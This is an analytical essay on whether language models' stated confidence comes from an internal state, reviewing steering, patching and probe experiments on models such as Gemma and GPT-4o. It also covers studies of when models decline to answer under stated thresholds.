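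Training a model to match its stated confidence to the consistency of its sampled answers makes its statements more useful to users, but makes the match a weaker test of whether the model has degrees of confidence. The model might learn to read an internal measure of confidence, or it might only learn a better rule about which questions tend to produce varied answers, and the training rewards either. A match on unfamiliar topics would make the second explanation less likely but wouldn't rule it out, because many cues, such as rare names and long questions, work across topics.

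Researchers could remove those cues by controlling what the model knows. Suppose they take a model that already hedges well, invent 200 towns, and train the model on 20 sentences about each town's mayor. For half of the towns, all 20 sentences about a town name the same mayor, while for the other half each sentence names a different one. The sentences are equally short and blunt, the names are equally rare, and no sentence contains a hedge. If the model then says "almost certain" about the first group of towns and "maybe" about the second, it can't be relying on the topic, the tone or the rarity of the names, so its wording must depend on how settled its answer is. That would be good evidence against a simple wording rule, but the model might be using only the probabilities of the names as next tokens, and not a separate estimate of whether its answer is true.

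## Whether stated confidence is read from an inner state

Suppose a model answers that Canberra is the capital of Australia and then, when asked how confident it is, says "almost certain". If the model reads that rating from an inner state, changing the state should change the rating. Researchers can test this on models whose weights anyone can download, by altering the model's internal values while it runs.

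### Intervening on a running network

A model's activations can be pictured as a grid, with a column for each token of the text and a row for each layer, or processing block. Each cell contains a list of several thousand numbers. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers, so a text of 200 tokens takes up 12,400 cells. Through a mechanism called *attention*, a cell can draw on cells in earlier columns but not later ones, so what the model computes at one token can't depend on the tokens after it.

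In *steering*, researchers add a list of numbers, called a vector, to one or more cells. To get a vector for confidence, they can average the activations from answers the model rated as high-confidence and subtract the average from answers it rated as low-confidence. Suppose a cell held only two numbers, which averaged 5 and 2 in the first group and 3 and 2 in the second. The difference is 2 and 0, so adding this vector raises the first number and leaves the second unchanged. If the model's confidence ratings then go up, they probably depend on the first number.

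*Patching* copies a cell from one run of the model into another. Researchers might garble the answer in the prompt, which removes the information about its quality, and then copy in a single cell from the ungarbled run. If the original rating comes back, that cell contained enough information to produce it.

In a *swap*, the two runs are about different questions. Researchers could move a cell from the run about Canberra, where the model rated its answer "almost certain", into a run about an obscure television station. If the cell contains only facts about Canberra, this should only cause confusion. If it contains a degree of confidence, the rating for the television station should go up.

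Researchers can also replace a cell with an average over many runs, which tests whether the model needs that cell. They can also block one cell from drawing on another, which shows the route information takes. Unlike a probe, all these methods can show that the model uses a quantity.

### Choosing an answer and evaluating it

If a model does read its confidence from an inner state, that state could be one of two kinds, which psychologists and neuroscientists distinguish in people. Suppose someone watches a cloud of moving dots and has to say whether most are going left or right. On a *first-order* account, evidence for each direction builds up in her brain and determines both her choice and her confidence. On a *second-order* account, her confidence comes from a separate evaluation of the choice, which can use other information, such as whether she blinked at the wrong moment or her finger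 slipped.

Kumaran and colleagues apply this distinction to language models. On a first-order account, a model's stated confidence is read from the token probabilities used to select its answer. On a second-order account, the model separately evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

The two accounts differ most when the model makes a mistake. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" because "Sydney" was by far the most probable token. If its confidence is a readout of that probability, its confidence will be high too. A model that evaluates its answer separately could say "Sydney" and then rate the answer as unlikely.

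### The line break after the answer

Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma answer thousands of trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, and it got 77 per cent right. Then they gave it a prompt that contained a question, its own earlier answer, a line break, instructions to choose one of ten confidence classes, and finally the word "Confidence" and a colon. Gemma produces its rating at that last colon.

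The line break in the prompt comes after the answer but before the instructions, so Gemma processes it before reaching the request for a rating. If Gemma computes its confidence only on request, there should be no confidence at the line break to interfere with. If it evaluates the answer without being asked and stores the result there, changing that result should change the rating.

For the steering experiment, Kumaran and colleagues made a vector by subtracting Gemma's average activations for 25 answers it had rated "No chance" from those for 25 it had rated "Almost certain". All fifty answers were correct, so the vector reflects a difference in confidence, not in correctness. They also checked that the answers in their data contained no hedges, because otherwise the vector might only have recorded that a word like "maybe" had appeared earlier.

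On 200 other questions, adding the vector at the line break raised Gemma's confidence ratings and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was largest at layers 21 to 25 for the line break and at layers 30 to 35 for the final colon. One would expect this order if Gemma stores its confidence at the line break and then passes it on. Adding or subtracting the vector had no effect at the token right after the line break, or at the colon just before the answer, where Gemma had chosen the answer's first word.

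The patching results support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Kumaran and colleagues took answers that Gemma had rated highly and replaced their tokens with averages, and Gemma's ratings fell to the lowest class. Restoring only the line break, at layer 25, recovered 24 per cent of the lost confidence, while restoring the token next to it recovered none. So the line break contains some, but not all, of what the rating depends on.

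In the swap experiment, 400 runs with high ratings and 400 with low ratings each received the line-break activations of another run. Ratings fell when high-rated runs received activations from low-rated ones, and rose in the opposite case. Swaps between two high-rated runs or two low-rated runs had less effect. Kumaran and colleagues matched the runs for the length of the questions and answers, so length can't explain the difference. This is probably their best evidence, because the activations moved Gemma's rating toward that of the run they came from, even though that run answered a different question.

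Blocking attention between tokens showed the route by which information reaches the rating. Blocking the final colon from attending to the question or the answer changed about 10 per cent of the ratings, no more than blocking it from an irrelevant token. So Gemma doesn't seem to go back and reassess the answer when it gives the rating. Blocking the colon from the line break also had no effect at first, but the instructions put more than a hundred tokens between the two, and the information could have travelled through those. With a much shorter prompt that asked only for a digit from 0 to 9, the same block changed about 21 per cent of the ratings. Blocking the line break from the answer changed about 20 per cent, at earlier layers.

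Kumaran and colleagues repeated the main experiments on mathematics and multiple-choice questions and on two other models, with broadly similar results. The exception was Magistral Small, which reasons in writing before it answers. Replacing the line break with an average made no difference in that model, apparently because the written reasoning contained the same information. Kumaran and colleagues regard storage at the line break as the main but not the only source of stated confidence in the cases they studied.

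These experiments are good evidence that Gemma's ratings depend on a graded inner quantity that exists before anyone asks for a rating. This rules out a simple version of the wording-only hypothesis, in which the model picks an adverb to suit the topic when it has to produce one. But a more elaborate version could still be true. Gemma could store only a score for how rare the names are at the line break and later turn it into a rating. A swap would then transfer the rarity score from one run to another, and the rating would change with it.

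If the rule used only the question, its result should be available before the answer. But a probe at the colon before the answer explained only about 20 per cent of the variation in Gemma's ratings, compared with about 75 per cent at the line break. Most of what determines the rating therefore seems to come from the answer, or from the answer and question together. A rule based on how familiar the answer looks would still fit all the results.

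### What token probabilities leave unexplained

Kumaran and colleagues also tested how well Gemma's token probabilities predicted its ratings. They used six summaries of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, including the average, the lowest and the highest. Together, the six explained about 10 per cent of the variance in the ratings (*R²* = 0.10).

Adding the activations at the line break raised the share by another 38 percentage points, to about 48 per cent. Those 38 points are what the activations explain beyond the token probabilities. The figure of about 75 per cent is the total explained by a probe that predicted the ratings from the line break alone. It is presumably higher than 48 because it comes from a separate analysis, with a different setting for how strongly the probe penalises large weights. Both figures measure how well the ratings Gemma gives can be predicted, not whether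 its answers are right.

Because token probabilities explain so little of the variance in stated confidence, Kumaran and colleagues conclude that it comes from a richer evaluation of the answer, as second-order accounts hold. They are surely right that stated confidence doesn't simply report how probable the answer's words were. But the remaining variance could come from many things, including a habit of giving lower ratings on certain subjects. If it came from a better evaluation of the answer, one might expect the ratings to separate right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities do. They did slightly worse, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75 for the average token probability.

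A subtler first-order account is also possible, because the six summaries cover only the answer that Gemma gave. Suppose Gemma gives "Fincher" a probability of 0.5 for each of two films. For the first film, the remaining 0.5 all goes to "Tarantino", while for the second it is spread over fifty directors. The summaries would be identical, but a model might well be more confident about the second film, where no other director is nearly as probable. A readout of the probabilities of all the possible answers would still be first-order, and it might explain some of the 38 points.

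The failure of steering just before the answer is some evidence against this, since Gemma's activations there determine which first words are probable. It would be more direct evidence if the quantity at the line break helped Gemma catch its own mistakes, which a pure first-order signal could not do. Kumaran and colleagues cite later work of their own suggesting that this quantity does help.

### Confidence in an answer because one gave it

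A separate evaluation can still be a poor one. *Wired for Overconfidence* studied two much smaller models, each with 3 billion parameters, which answered a question and then rated their answer from 0 to 99. It focused on wrong answers that the models rated highly. It replaced each of these answers in the prompt with a different one and measured how much the model's preference for high numbers over low ones fell.

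For example, one of the models, Qwen2.5-3B, answered that Henry Feilden was an architect. The replacements were "politician", which is correct, "political leader", "priest" and "board game". Across many such questions, the measure fell by 8.5 for the correct answer, 8.2 for another wording of it, 7.7 for a plausible wrong answer and 8.7 for an unrelated phrase. If the model were evaluating how well an answer fits the question, the measure should fall much more for "board game" than for "politician". The model seems to have been confident in "architect" largely because it had given that answer.

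However, the experiment initially included only cases in which putting in the correct answer sharply lowered the model's confidence. When the researchers separately examined cases in which the correct answer raised it, they found that different parts of the network were responsible, with no overlap among the ten most important. So even this small model may have some parts that respond to the truth, alongside those that favour its own answers.

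The parts of the network that raised confidence were also mostly distinct from those that retrieved the answer, with only about three of the top ten in common. This fits the idea that confidence is computed separately, but here that computation made the ratings worse. Subtracting a fixed vector from the ten most important parts reduced Qwen's expected calibration error on one set of questions from 0.49 to 0.11. However, lowering every rating would improve the calibration of almost any overconfident model, whether or not it could distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

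### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

If stated confidence comes from an inner state that is only a fair guide to the truth, the network might contain a better guide elsewhere. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that it does. They studied three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama, Qwen and Mistral) and used three kinds of prompt. One asked the model to solve a problem without mentioning confidence, another asked it to rate its chance of solving the problem without solving it, and the third asked for both.

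With the first prompt, they had the model try each problem 50 times and recorded the share of attempts it got right. They then trained a probe to predict this share from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe reached an *R²* of 0.55 on new problems. A second probe, which predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only for a rating, reached 0.85.

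A probe has one weight for each activation, so its weights form a vector too. The *cosine* between two such vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (*orthogonal*) and −1 if they point in opposite directions. At every layer, the cosine between the accuracy probe and the confidence probe was below 0.04. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about how likely it is to succeed but doesn't use that information when it states its confidence. This is a version of the unread-scale hypothesis.

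Miao and Ungar also compared two other vectors. One was the difference between the model's average activations on problems with high and low confidence, and the other was the same difference for high and low accuracy. When the model only had to rate its confidence, their cosine similarity reached 0.26. When it also had to solve the problem, the similarity was negative at every layer and fell as low as −0.63. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging the chance of success.

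That explanation doesn't fit the set-up very well. Under the combined prompt, the model has to give its rating before its solution, and Miao and Ungar took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had started to reason. The negative cosine therefore can't be an effect of having reasoned about the problem, though it might reflect some preparation for solving it.

### Orthogonal weights with correlated readings

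When activations are correlated, two probes' readings can rise and fall together even if the cosine between their weights is near zero. A cosine near zero therefore doesn't show that a model's stated confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, because that depends on the readings. Suppose a network has only two activations, each of which is always 1 or −1, and we record them for 20 questions.

| Number of questions | First activation | Second activation |
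|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the accuracy probe reads only the first activation, with weights of 1 and 0, and the confidence probe reads only the second, with weights of 0 and 1. The two sets of weights are exactly orthogonal, yet the probes agree on 18 of 20 questions, and their readings have a correlation of 0.8. The model's confidence would therefore predict its accuracy very well.

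In general, if *w* and *v* are the two sets of weights and Σ is the table of covariances between the activations, the correlation between the readings is

$$\frac{w^{\top}\Sigma v}{\sqrt{(w^{\top}\Sigma w)(v^{\top}\Sigma v)}}$$

The cosine is the same formula without Σ. The two are guaranteed to be equal only if the activations are uncorrelated and all have the same variance, which is not true of real networks.

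Conversely, if the confidence probe had weights of −0.8 and 1, its cosine with the accuracy probe would be about −0.62, but their readings would be uncorrelated.

The example also shows why the cosine of 0.04 is hard to compare with the cosines of 0.26 and −0.63. The first comes from probe weights, and the other two come from differences between averages. In the table, questions where the first activation is 1 have a first activation 2 higher and a second activation 1.6 higher, on average, than questions where it is −1. If we group the questions by the second activation instead, the differences are 1.6 and 2. The vectors (2, 1.6) and (1.6, 2) have a cosine of about 0.98, although the probes for the same two quantities have a cosine of 0.

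A cosine near zero isn't surprising in itself. Two vectors of 3,000 random numbers typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so almost any two unrelated directions in a network are nearly orthogonal.

Miao and Ungar recognise that comparing single sets of weights isn't enough, and they give better evidence in an appendix. They found several directions that helped to predict confidence and several that helped to predict accuracy, then looked for the combinations whose readings were most strongly correlated. The highest correlation at any layer was 0.40, and at most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. When they removed ten directions that carried information about accuracy, the confidence probe kept 96 to 99 per cent of its *R²*. So in these models confidence and accuracy seem to be largely but not entirely separate.

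### Whether the two studies conflict

Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as the result of "sophisticated self-evaluation", while Miao and Ungar describe it as a failure to report what the model knows. These descriptions need not conflict, because the two studies asked the models different things. Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma rate an answer it had already given. Miao and Ungar asked models to rate their chance of solving a problem they had not attempted. Those models had no answer to evaluate, so they could not have done the kind of evaluation that Kumaran and colleagues describe. Similarly, a student who has just checked her working and a student who is seeing the exam question for the first time may both say they are 80 per cent confident, but on very different grounds.

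The models also differ. Gemma 3 27B is about three times the size of the others, and Kumaran and colleagues used a version trained to follow instructions, whereas Miao and Ungar's main results are for models without that training.

The central findings are also compatible. A model could read its stated confidence from an inner state, as Kumaran and colleagues found, even if that state is a mediocre guide to accuracy and the model fails to use better information elsewhere in its network. Gemma's AUROC of 0.71 suggests something like this, since it is well above chance but below the 0.75 that its token probabilities achieve. If Gemma used all the information it had, its AUROC would presumably be at least 0.75.

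The two studies would really conflict if they disagreed about the same model on the same task. To test this, one could train both of Miao and Ungar's probes at Gemma's line break and compare their readings for each answer. One could then steer Gemma along the accuracy vector. If its ratings changed, Gemma would be using the accuracy information after all. If they didn't, the information might be unused, or the vector might be usable only by a probe.

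### A direction for hedging

The models discussed so far stated their confidence as a number or as one of a fixed set of classes, but chatbot users more often see phrases like "I think" and "I'm not sure, but". Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of these phrases in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*. They asked each model to answer trivia questions and to hedge if it was uncertain, and had another language model score how uncertain each answer sounded. Then they took the average activations for the questions with the most uncertain answers and subtracted the average for the questions with the most assertive answers.

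Adding the resulting vector made all three models sound less certain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A vector derived from one set of questions also worked on two other sets. This suggests that something inside a model controls how much it hedges, whatever the topic.

A mechanism that controls how much a model hedges does not show that the model has degrees of confidence, because the wording-only hypothesis also predicts such a mechanism. It also matters what determines how much the model hedges. Ji and colleagues compared how uncertain models sounded with how much the meaning of their answers varied when they answered the same question ten times. The correlation averaged about 0.3 in the smaller models and 0.60 in a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama.

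The low correlations are partly an artefact of refusals. If a model says "I don't know" ten times, it sounds as uncertain as possible, but its answers don't vary at all. The correlation was only 0.05 on the set of questions that the smaller Llama refused most often (43 per cent of the time), compared with 0.59 on the set it refused least often.

Refusals also make it less clear what the vector represents. The scoring gives refusals the highest uncertainty, so the questions at the uncertain end probably included many that the models declined to answer. The vector may therefore partly separate answering from refusing, as well as confident wording from hedged wording. When Ji and colleagues used it to make models hedge on answers that were likely to be false, Mistral's refusals rose from 8 to 21 per cent. The intervention did make false answers sound less sure. On one set of questions, the share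 of Llama's responses that were both false and confident fell from 40 to 26 per cent, while a random vector reduced it only to 35 per cent.

### Confidence or a confident manner

The three steering studies obtained their vectors in different ways, which affects what the vectors could represent. Kumaran and colleagues compared answers that Gemma rated high or low without being pushed toward either rating. Ji and colleagues invited the models to hedge but did not specify when. Miao and Ungar told the models how confident to be.

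They did this by adding notes to the prompt that asked for a rating. In one note, they told the model that it was "extremely uncertain" about its mathematical abilities and should rate most problems below 20. In another, they told it that it was a capable problem solver and should not underestimate itself. They used ten notes, a few of which asked only for honesty, and an eleventh version of the prompt with no note. For each problem, Miao and Ungar subtracted the average activations for ratings below 25 from those for ratings above 75.

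Comparing ratings of the same problem sensibly removes differences in difficulty and topic, but it doesn't seem to remove the influence of how the prompt is framed, though Miao and Ungar say it does. Within a single problem, the note is the main thing that varies, and the model would be about as likely to solve the problem, if it tried, whichever note came with the request for a rating. The vector may therefore represent the difference between having to sound sure and having to sound unsure. The method would then be like trying to find what confidence does in the brain by scanning actors told to play confident and timid characters.

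At one strength, the vector lowered Mistral's average confidence rating on mathematics problems from 65 to 23, and at the opposite strength it raised the rating to 99. A vector from mathematics problems also worked on trivia, and vectors from base models worked on versions trained to follow instructions. But a vector for speaking confidently would have the same effects, because people can sound sure of themselves on any subject.

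The strength of the steering is another reason for caution, because a very large vector could change a rating through mechanisms the model never normally uses. At their highest setting in these tests, Miao and Ungar added a vector 75 per cent as long as a typical activation. The main experiment by Kumaran and colleagues used vectors only 6 or 15 per cent as long as a typical activation, which kept Gemma's activations close to their normal range. Miao and Ungar also report that when a model had to rate and solve in one response, stronger steering made it worse at solving. This might mean that the vector affects more than the choice of words, or only that it disrupts the model.

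The vector is still useful. Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to estimate how likely the model was to solve each problem, then steered its rating towards that estimate. For Mistral, this reduced the expected calibration error from 0.35 to 0.03. But this corrects the rating from outside, and the model still has no working connection of its own between how likely it is to be right and the rating it gives.

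An instruction can also change how confident someone really is. A pupil whose teacher tells him he is bad at mathematics may come to believe it, or he may just say what she wants to hear. Either could happen in a model, and a change in its ratings alone can't show which did. It would help to know whether the vector also changes what the model does when it isn't giving ratings, such as whether it declines to answer.

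Kumaran and colleagues point out that they did not study instructions to respond "confidently" or "uncertainly", which could change either the stored confidence or only the later choice of words. Readings at Gemma's line break could help distinguish the two. If we put the instruction "Be very cautious" after the answer, it can't affect the line break, which Gemma has already processed, so any fall in the rating must come from a later change. If we put it before the question and the rating falls while the reading at the line break stays the same, the instruction has probably changed only how Gemma talks. If the reading falls too, the instruction has changed the quantity that Gemma's ratings normally depend on. We could then test whether that quantity falls more for wrong answers than for right ones, as it should if the instruction makes Gemma more careful rather than less confident in every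 answer alike.

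## Whether the inner state guides anything besides wording

An inner quantity that affected only whether a model said "almost certain" or "possibly" would be a poor candidate for confidence. If a colleague called half of his answers doubtful but never looked one up or told anyone to ask someone else, we would suspect that he didn't really doubt them. A quantity that also determines whether a model answers at all is a better candidate, because it comes closer to meeting the criterion of use, which requires a representation to affect what the model does in the way a belief would. Declining to answer is a convenient test because it hardly depends on tone. In the main experiments, the model outputs a single digit, and one of the digits means that it declines.

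The fullest set of experiments is in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. The study had four phases and used 1,000 factual questions with four options each. One question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, with the options Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate.

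### Declining without a stated threshold

In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. For each answer, the researchers recorded a *token confidence*, which was the probability of the chosen digit after they adjusted the temperature so that such probabilities matched the share of right answers on a separate set of questions. They also recorded a stated confidence by showing each model its own answer in a separate conversation and asking how likely it was to be correct.

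In the second phase, the same questions came with a fifth option, declining to answer. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. GPT-4o had answered 63.7 per cent of the questions correctly when it had to choose. With the option to decline, it declined 56.6 per cent and answered 69.1 per cent of the rest correctly.

GPT-4o's token confidence in the first phase, when it could not yet decline, predicted which questions it declined in the second. The paper puts the point of even odds, where the model is as likely to decline as to answer, at about 77 per cent confidence. That figure seems to come from a regression that also includes several features of the question. The regression on token confidence *c* alone is

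$$\Pr(\text{decline}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2.746 - 4.871c)}}$$

and it gives even odds at 2.746 divided by 4.871, or about 56 per cent. So the exact location is uncertain. On either version, though, the chance of declining changes by degrees. With the formula above, it is about 0.78 at a confidence of 0.3 and 0.24 at a confidence of 0.8.

A rule about rare names could also make a model less confident and more likely to decline. The researchers therefore compared confidence with other predictors: how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs with the options shuffled, how closely Wikipedia articles matched the question, and ten summary measures of its wording and topic. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these. The ten measures captured only 23 per cent of the variation in the questions, so they could have missed a cue. But a check on Gemma 3 27B makes a simple rule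 unlikely. Its activations at the end of the question, before it had read the options, predicted neither its token confidence nor its stated confidence. If the rarity of a name in the question had set Gemma's confidence, a probe of those activations should have found some trace of it.

A more serious objection is that token confidence comes from the same distribution as the choice. Suppose that the digit for declining, the fifth option, always has a logit of 2. On one question, the best answer has a logit of 3 and the other three have 0, so the model's token confidence without the fifth option is 0.87. On another, the best answer has a logit of 1 and the others have 0, so its token confidence is 0.48. With the fifth option available, the model will favour answering the first question and declining the second. This follows from the relative sizes of the five logits, although it looks as though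 the model has compared its confidence with a threshold. The researchers accept that this part of their evidence fits such an account.

A competition like this may simply be how a model uses its confidence, and that reading is reasonable if the same strengths also affect something besides the choice of digit. Otherwise, they are hard to distinguish from a tendency to choose one digit over another.

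### Steering Gemma towards an answer

The third phase tested cause and effect in Gemma because GPT-4o's activations are not public. The researchers took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. In 25, the chosen option was much more probable than declining, and in the other 25 it was only slightly more probable (0.29 against 0.27 on average). They made a steering vector from the difference between the two groups and added it at the end of the prompt on 500 new questions. At its strongest, the vector was only 6 per cent as long as a typical activation.

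Without steering, Gemma declined to answer about 28 per cent of the questions. It declined 66.5 per cent when the researchers steered it as far as they could towards low confidence, and 7.0 per cent when they steered it towards high confidence. They estimated that about 67 per cent of the effect came from the change in confidence and about 26 per cent from a change in how readily Gemma declined at a given level of confidence.

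This shows that a small change to Gemma's inner state can greatly change what it does, but it is weaker evidence that the state is confidence. Gemma outputs the most probable digit, so it declines exactly when 5, the digit for declining, is more probable than any of the options. The researchers measured "shifted confidence" as the change in the gap between these same probabilities. Anything that made Gemma decline less often, even a bias against the digit 5, would have to change that gap. The vector also came from questions on which the gap was large or small, so it may represent a tendency to answer.

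Gemma's accuracy doesn't show whether steering changed its confidence or only its willingness to answer. Under the most cautious steering, it answered a third of the questions and got 59.2 per cent of those right. Under the boldest, it answered 93 per cent and got 53.7 per cent of those right. When it had to answer every question, it got 55.1 per cent right, so the questions it still answered under the most cautious steering were only slightly easier for it than the rest. A better test would reverse the task, so that Gemma had to answer only the questions it was unsure about.

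### At 80 per cent confidence, a threshold of 46

In the fourth phase, the researchers told each model to estimate privately how likely its answer was to be correct, and to answer only if the estimate was above a threshold. Otherwise, it was to decline by outputting the digit 5, which would refer the question to a better-informed model. The threshold ranged from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10.

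A scoring rule in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) shows why such a threshold makes sense. With a threshold of τ, a correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong answer loses τ, and declining earns nothing. If the probability of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

$$p(1-\tau) - (1-p)\tau = p - \tau$$

so it is worth answering exactly when *p* is above τ. At a threshold of 0.85, a model that is 90 per cent likely to be right should expect to gain 0.05 by answering, and one that is 80 per cent likely to be right should expect to lose 0.05.

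GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, and less often when its token confidence from the first phase was higher. The two had effects of about the same size. The researchers fitted a rule for the threshold at which GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or decline, given a confidence of *C* per cent:

$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

At 80 per cent confidence, GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or decline when the threshold is 144 − 97.6, or about 46 per cent. An ideal follower of the instruction would answer at every threshold up to 80. GPT-4o was also inconsistent around its even-odds point. Under the fitted rule, at 80 per cent confidence it would decline about 30 per cent of the time with a threshold of 20, and about 75 per cent of the time with a threshold of 80.

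When GPT-4o's confidence is below about 54 per cent, the even-odds threshold is negative, so the model would usually decline even if it were allowed to answer everything. This helps to explain why GPT-4o still declined 47 per cent of the questions in the study when the threshold was only 10 per cent, a result that Moon (2026) highlights in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*.

The researchers fitted the same kind of rule to three other models.

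| Model | Fitted rule for the even-odds threshold | At 80% confidence | At 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80*C* − 97.6 | 46 | 10 |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49*C* − 52.3 | 67 | 37 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05*C* − 8.5 | 76 | 55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66*C* + 1.0 | 54 | 41 |
| Ideal follower | *C* | 80 | 60 |

DeepSeek looks almost ideal here, but these rules leave out a term for question difficulty. The term hardly matters for GPT-4o. For DeepSeek, including it would raise the even-odds threshold by about 21 points on a question of average difficulty, which would make the model look too ready to answer.

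The fourth phase is better evidence of a graded quantity than the second, because the instruction changes while the question stays the same. Yet it doesn't quite show that a model compares its confidence with the threshold. Bigger numbers in the prompt might make a model more cautious about everything, and it might also tend to decline when no option stands out. Its behaviour would then depend on both the threshold and its confidence, even though it never compared them. A comparison should produce a sharp change in behaviour where confidence equals the threshold, but GPT-4o's change is so gradual that it is difficult to tell the two explanations apart.

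The results also depended on the prompt. With GPT-4o's instructions, Gemma declined fewer than 5 per cent of the questions until the threshold reached 80 per cent. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the instructions. At a threshold of 100 per cent, Gemma declined more than 80 per cent of the questions with 13 of the paraphrases, and the researchers used one with which it declined every question. Because they selected a prompt to which Gemma responded strongly, the size of its response to the threshold is not typical. The selection matters less for the finding that Gemma's earlier confidence predicted its choices, since the researchers did not select the prompt for that.

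They also left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it declined only 4 per cent of the questions in the second phase. This is statistically reasonable, since 40 cases would reveal little. But the results then cover only models that decline more often, and Llama may have had a good scale of confidence that it did not use to decide when to decline.

### One scale or two

The stated confidence from the first phase is useful here because it comes from a separate conversation, in which the model rates an answer it has already given. In all four models, adding this rating to token confidence improved predictions of which questions the model would decline. There would be no obvious reason for that improvement if the fifth digit merely competed with the other four. Adding token confidence to stated confidence also improved the predictions. For GPT-4o in the second phase, one measure of fit,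 on which higher is better, was 0.153 with token confidence alone, 0.148 with stated confidence alone and 0.215 with both.

Stated confidence and token confidence were only loosely related, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.43 (1 would be a perfect correlation). Stated confidence was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token confidence (0.5 is chance). So a model's stated confidence was not much better than chance at indicating whether its answer was right, but it was useful for predicting what the model would do. This counts against the idea that stated confidence is only a way of talking. A person who says she is unsure and then declines to answer is presumably reporting something about herself, even if she would have been right.

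These figures could come from a single scale behind both the models' choice of answer and their rating, rather than from two separate scales. Suppose each measure correlates with that one scale at 0.6 because each has errors of its own. If the errors are unrelated, the two measures will correlate at 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. The two together will also predict better than either alone, just as two imprecise thermometers give a better estimate of the same temperature than one.

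The researchers looked for a common source in Gemma's activations just before its answer. A probe on those activations explained 58 per cent of the variance in token confidence and 39 per cent in stated confidence, including much that the other measure could not predict. They conclude that both measures capture part of a richer, multidimensional representation. But those activations consist of thousands of numbers, which could easily encode two unrelated quantities separately.

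The activations also helped predict which questions Gemma would decline, with an AUROC of 0.77 for the part that the two measures of confidence left unexplained. The researchers recorded these activations in the first phase, when Gemma had no option to decline. They don't know what the extra information is, but it doesn't seem to be hidden knowledge of which answers are right, because a probe for correctness added nothing to the two measures.

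For a functionalist, the important question is whether the same quantity guides different kinds of behaviour. Smolin and Wilder's results favour a single quantity, at least in capable models, but they did not use token probabilities, where the second signal seems to appear. Researchers could help to settle this by changing only the quantity behind Gemma's ratings. If its willingness to answer also changed, by as much as the usual relation between ratings and willingness predicts, that would favour a single quantity. If its ratings changed but its willingness to answer didn't, "Gemma's confidence" would refer to at least two things.

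### Before the answer and after it

Gemma's confidence also seems to be held at different points in the text depending on the task. In the abstention study, steering at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, changed which questions Gemma declined to answer. In the free-answer experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, steering, patching and averaging at the corresponding point had no effect on Gemma's later confidence ratings. Those ratings depended on the line break after the answer.

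These results are compatible. In a multiple-choice question, Gemma can compare all candidate answers before it outputs anything. In a free-answer question, it has no complete answer to evaluate until it has written one. The experiments also measured different behaviors. One measured decisions to decline, which the last position in the prompt is well placed to influence because it directly produces the next token. The other measured ratings given after the answer, which can draw on later positions.

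Because of this difference, the two studies together don't show that the quantity at the line break, which affects Gemma's ratings, is also the one that makes it decline. One could test this by taking the confidence vector from the line break in the free-answer task and adding it before the answer in the multiple-choice task. If Gemma then declined less often, the two tasks would probably draw on the same quantity. If it declined just as often, they might still draw on the same quantity but in different formats.

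### Independent tests of stated thresholds

Tests by other researchers have been less encouraging. Moon tested four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at three stages of training each, on short-answer questions. At a threshold of 75 per cent, an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Without it, raising the threshold also made the models abstain less often.

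The failure is clearer on individual questions. If a model's confidence in an answer stays the same, it should never decline at a low threshold and then answer at a higher one. Some of Moon's models did this on up to 40 per cent of the questions. The threshold might have affected their confidence, but then they would have been using the threshold in a very odd way.

Moon also showed each model one of its own answers, told it how likely the answer was to be correct, and asked whether it would give the answer or abstain under a stated threshold. A model told "80 per cent" should answer at a threshold of 50 per cent and abstain at 90 per cent. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where 1 is perfect compliance and 0 is ignoring the threshold. These models had trouble applying a threshold even when they didn't need their own estimate of confidence, so their failure to follow thresholds elsewhere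 is poor evidence that they have no such estimate.

The models' stated confidence was slightly related to whether they answered. They answered about 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. A model that always acted on its stated confidence would show a difference of 100 percentage points.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer. Stated confidence stayed much the same as the penalty rose, as it should, because a larger penalty doesn't make an answer about Canberra less likely to be right. But a larger penalty should make a model answer less often, and the models kept answering even when the penalty for a mistake far exceeded the reward for a correct answer. This is almost the reverse of the unread-scale hypothesis, since the words may express a stable estimate that the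 models largely fail to use when deciding whether to answer.

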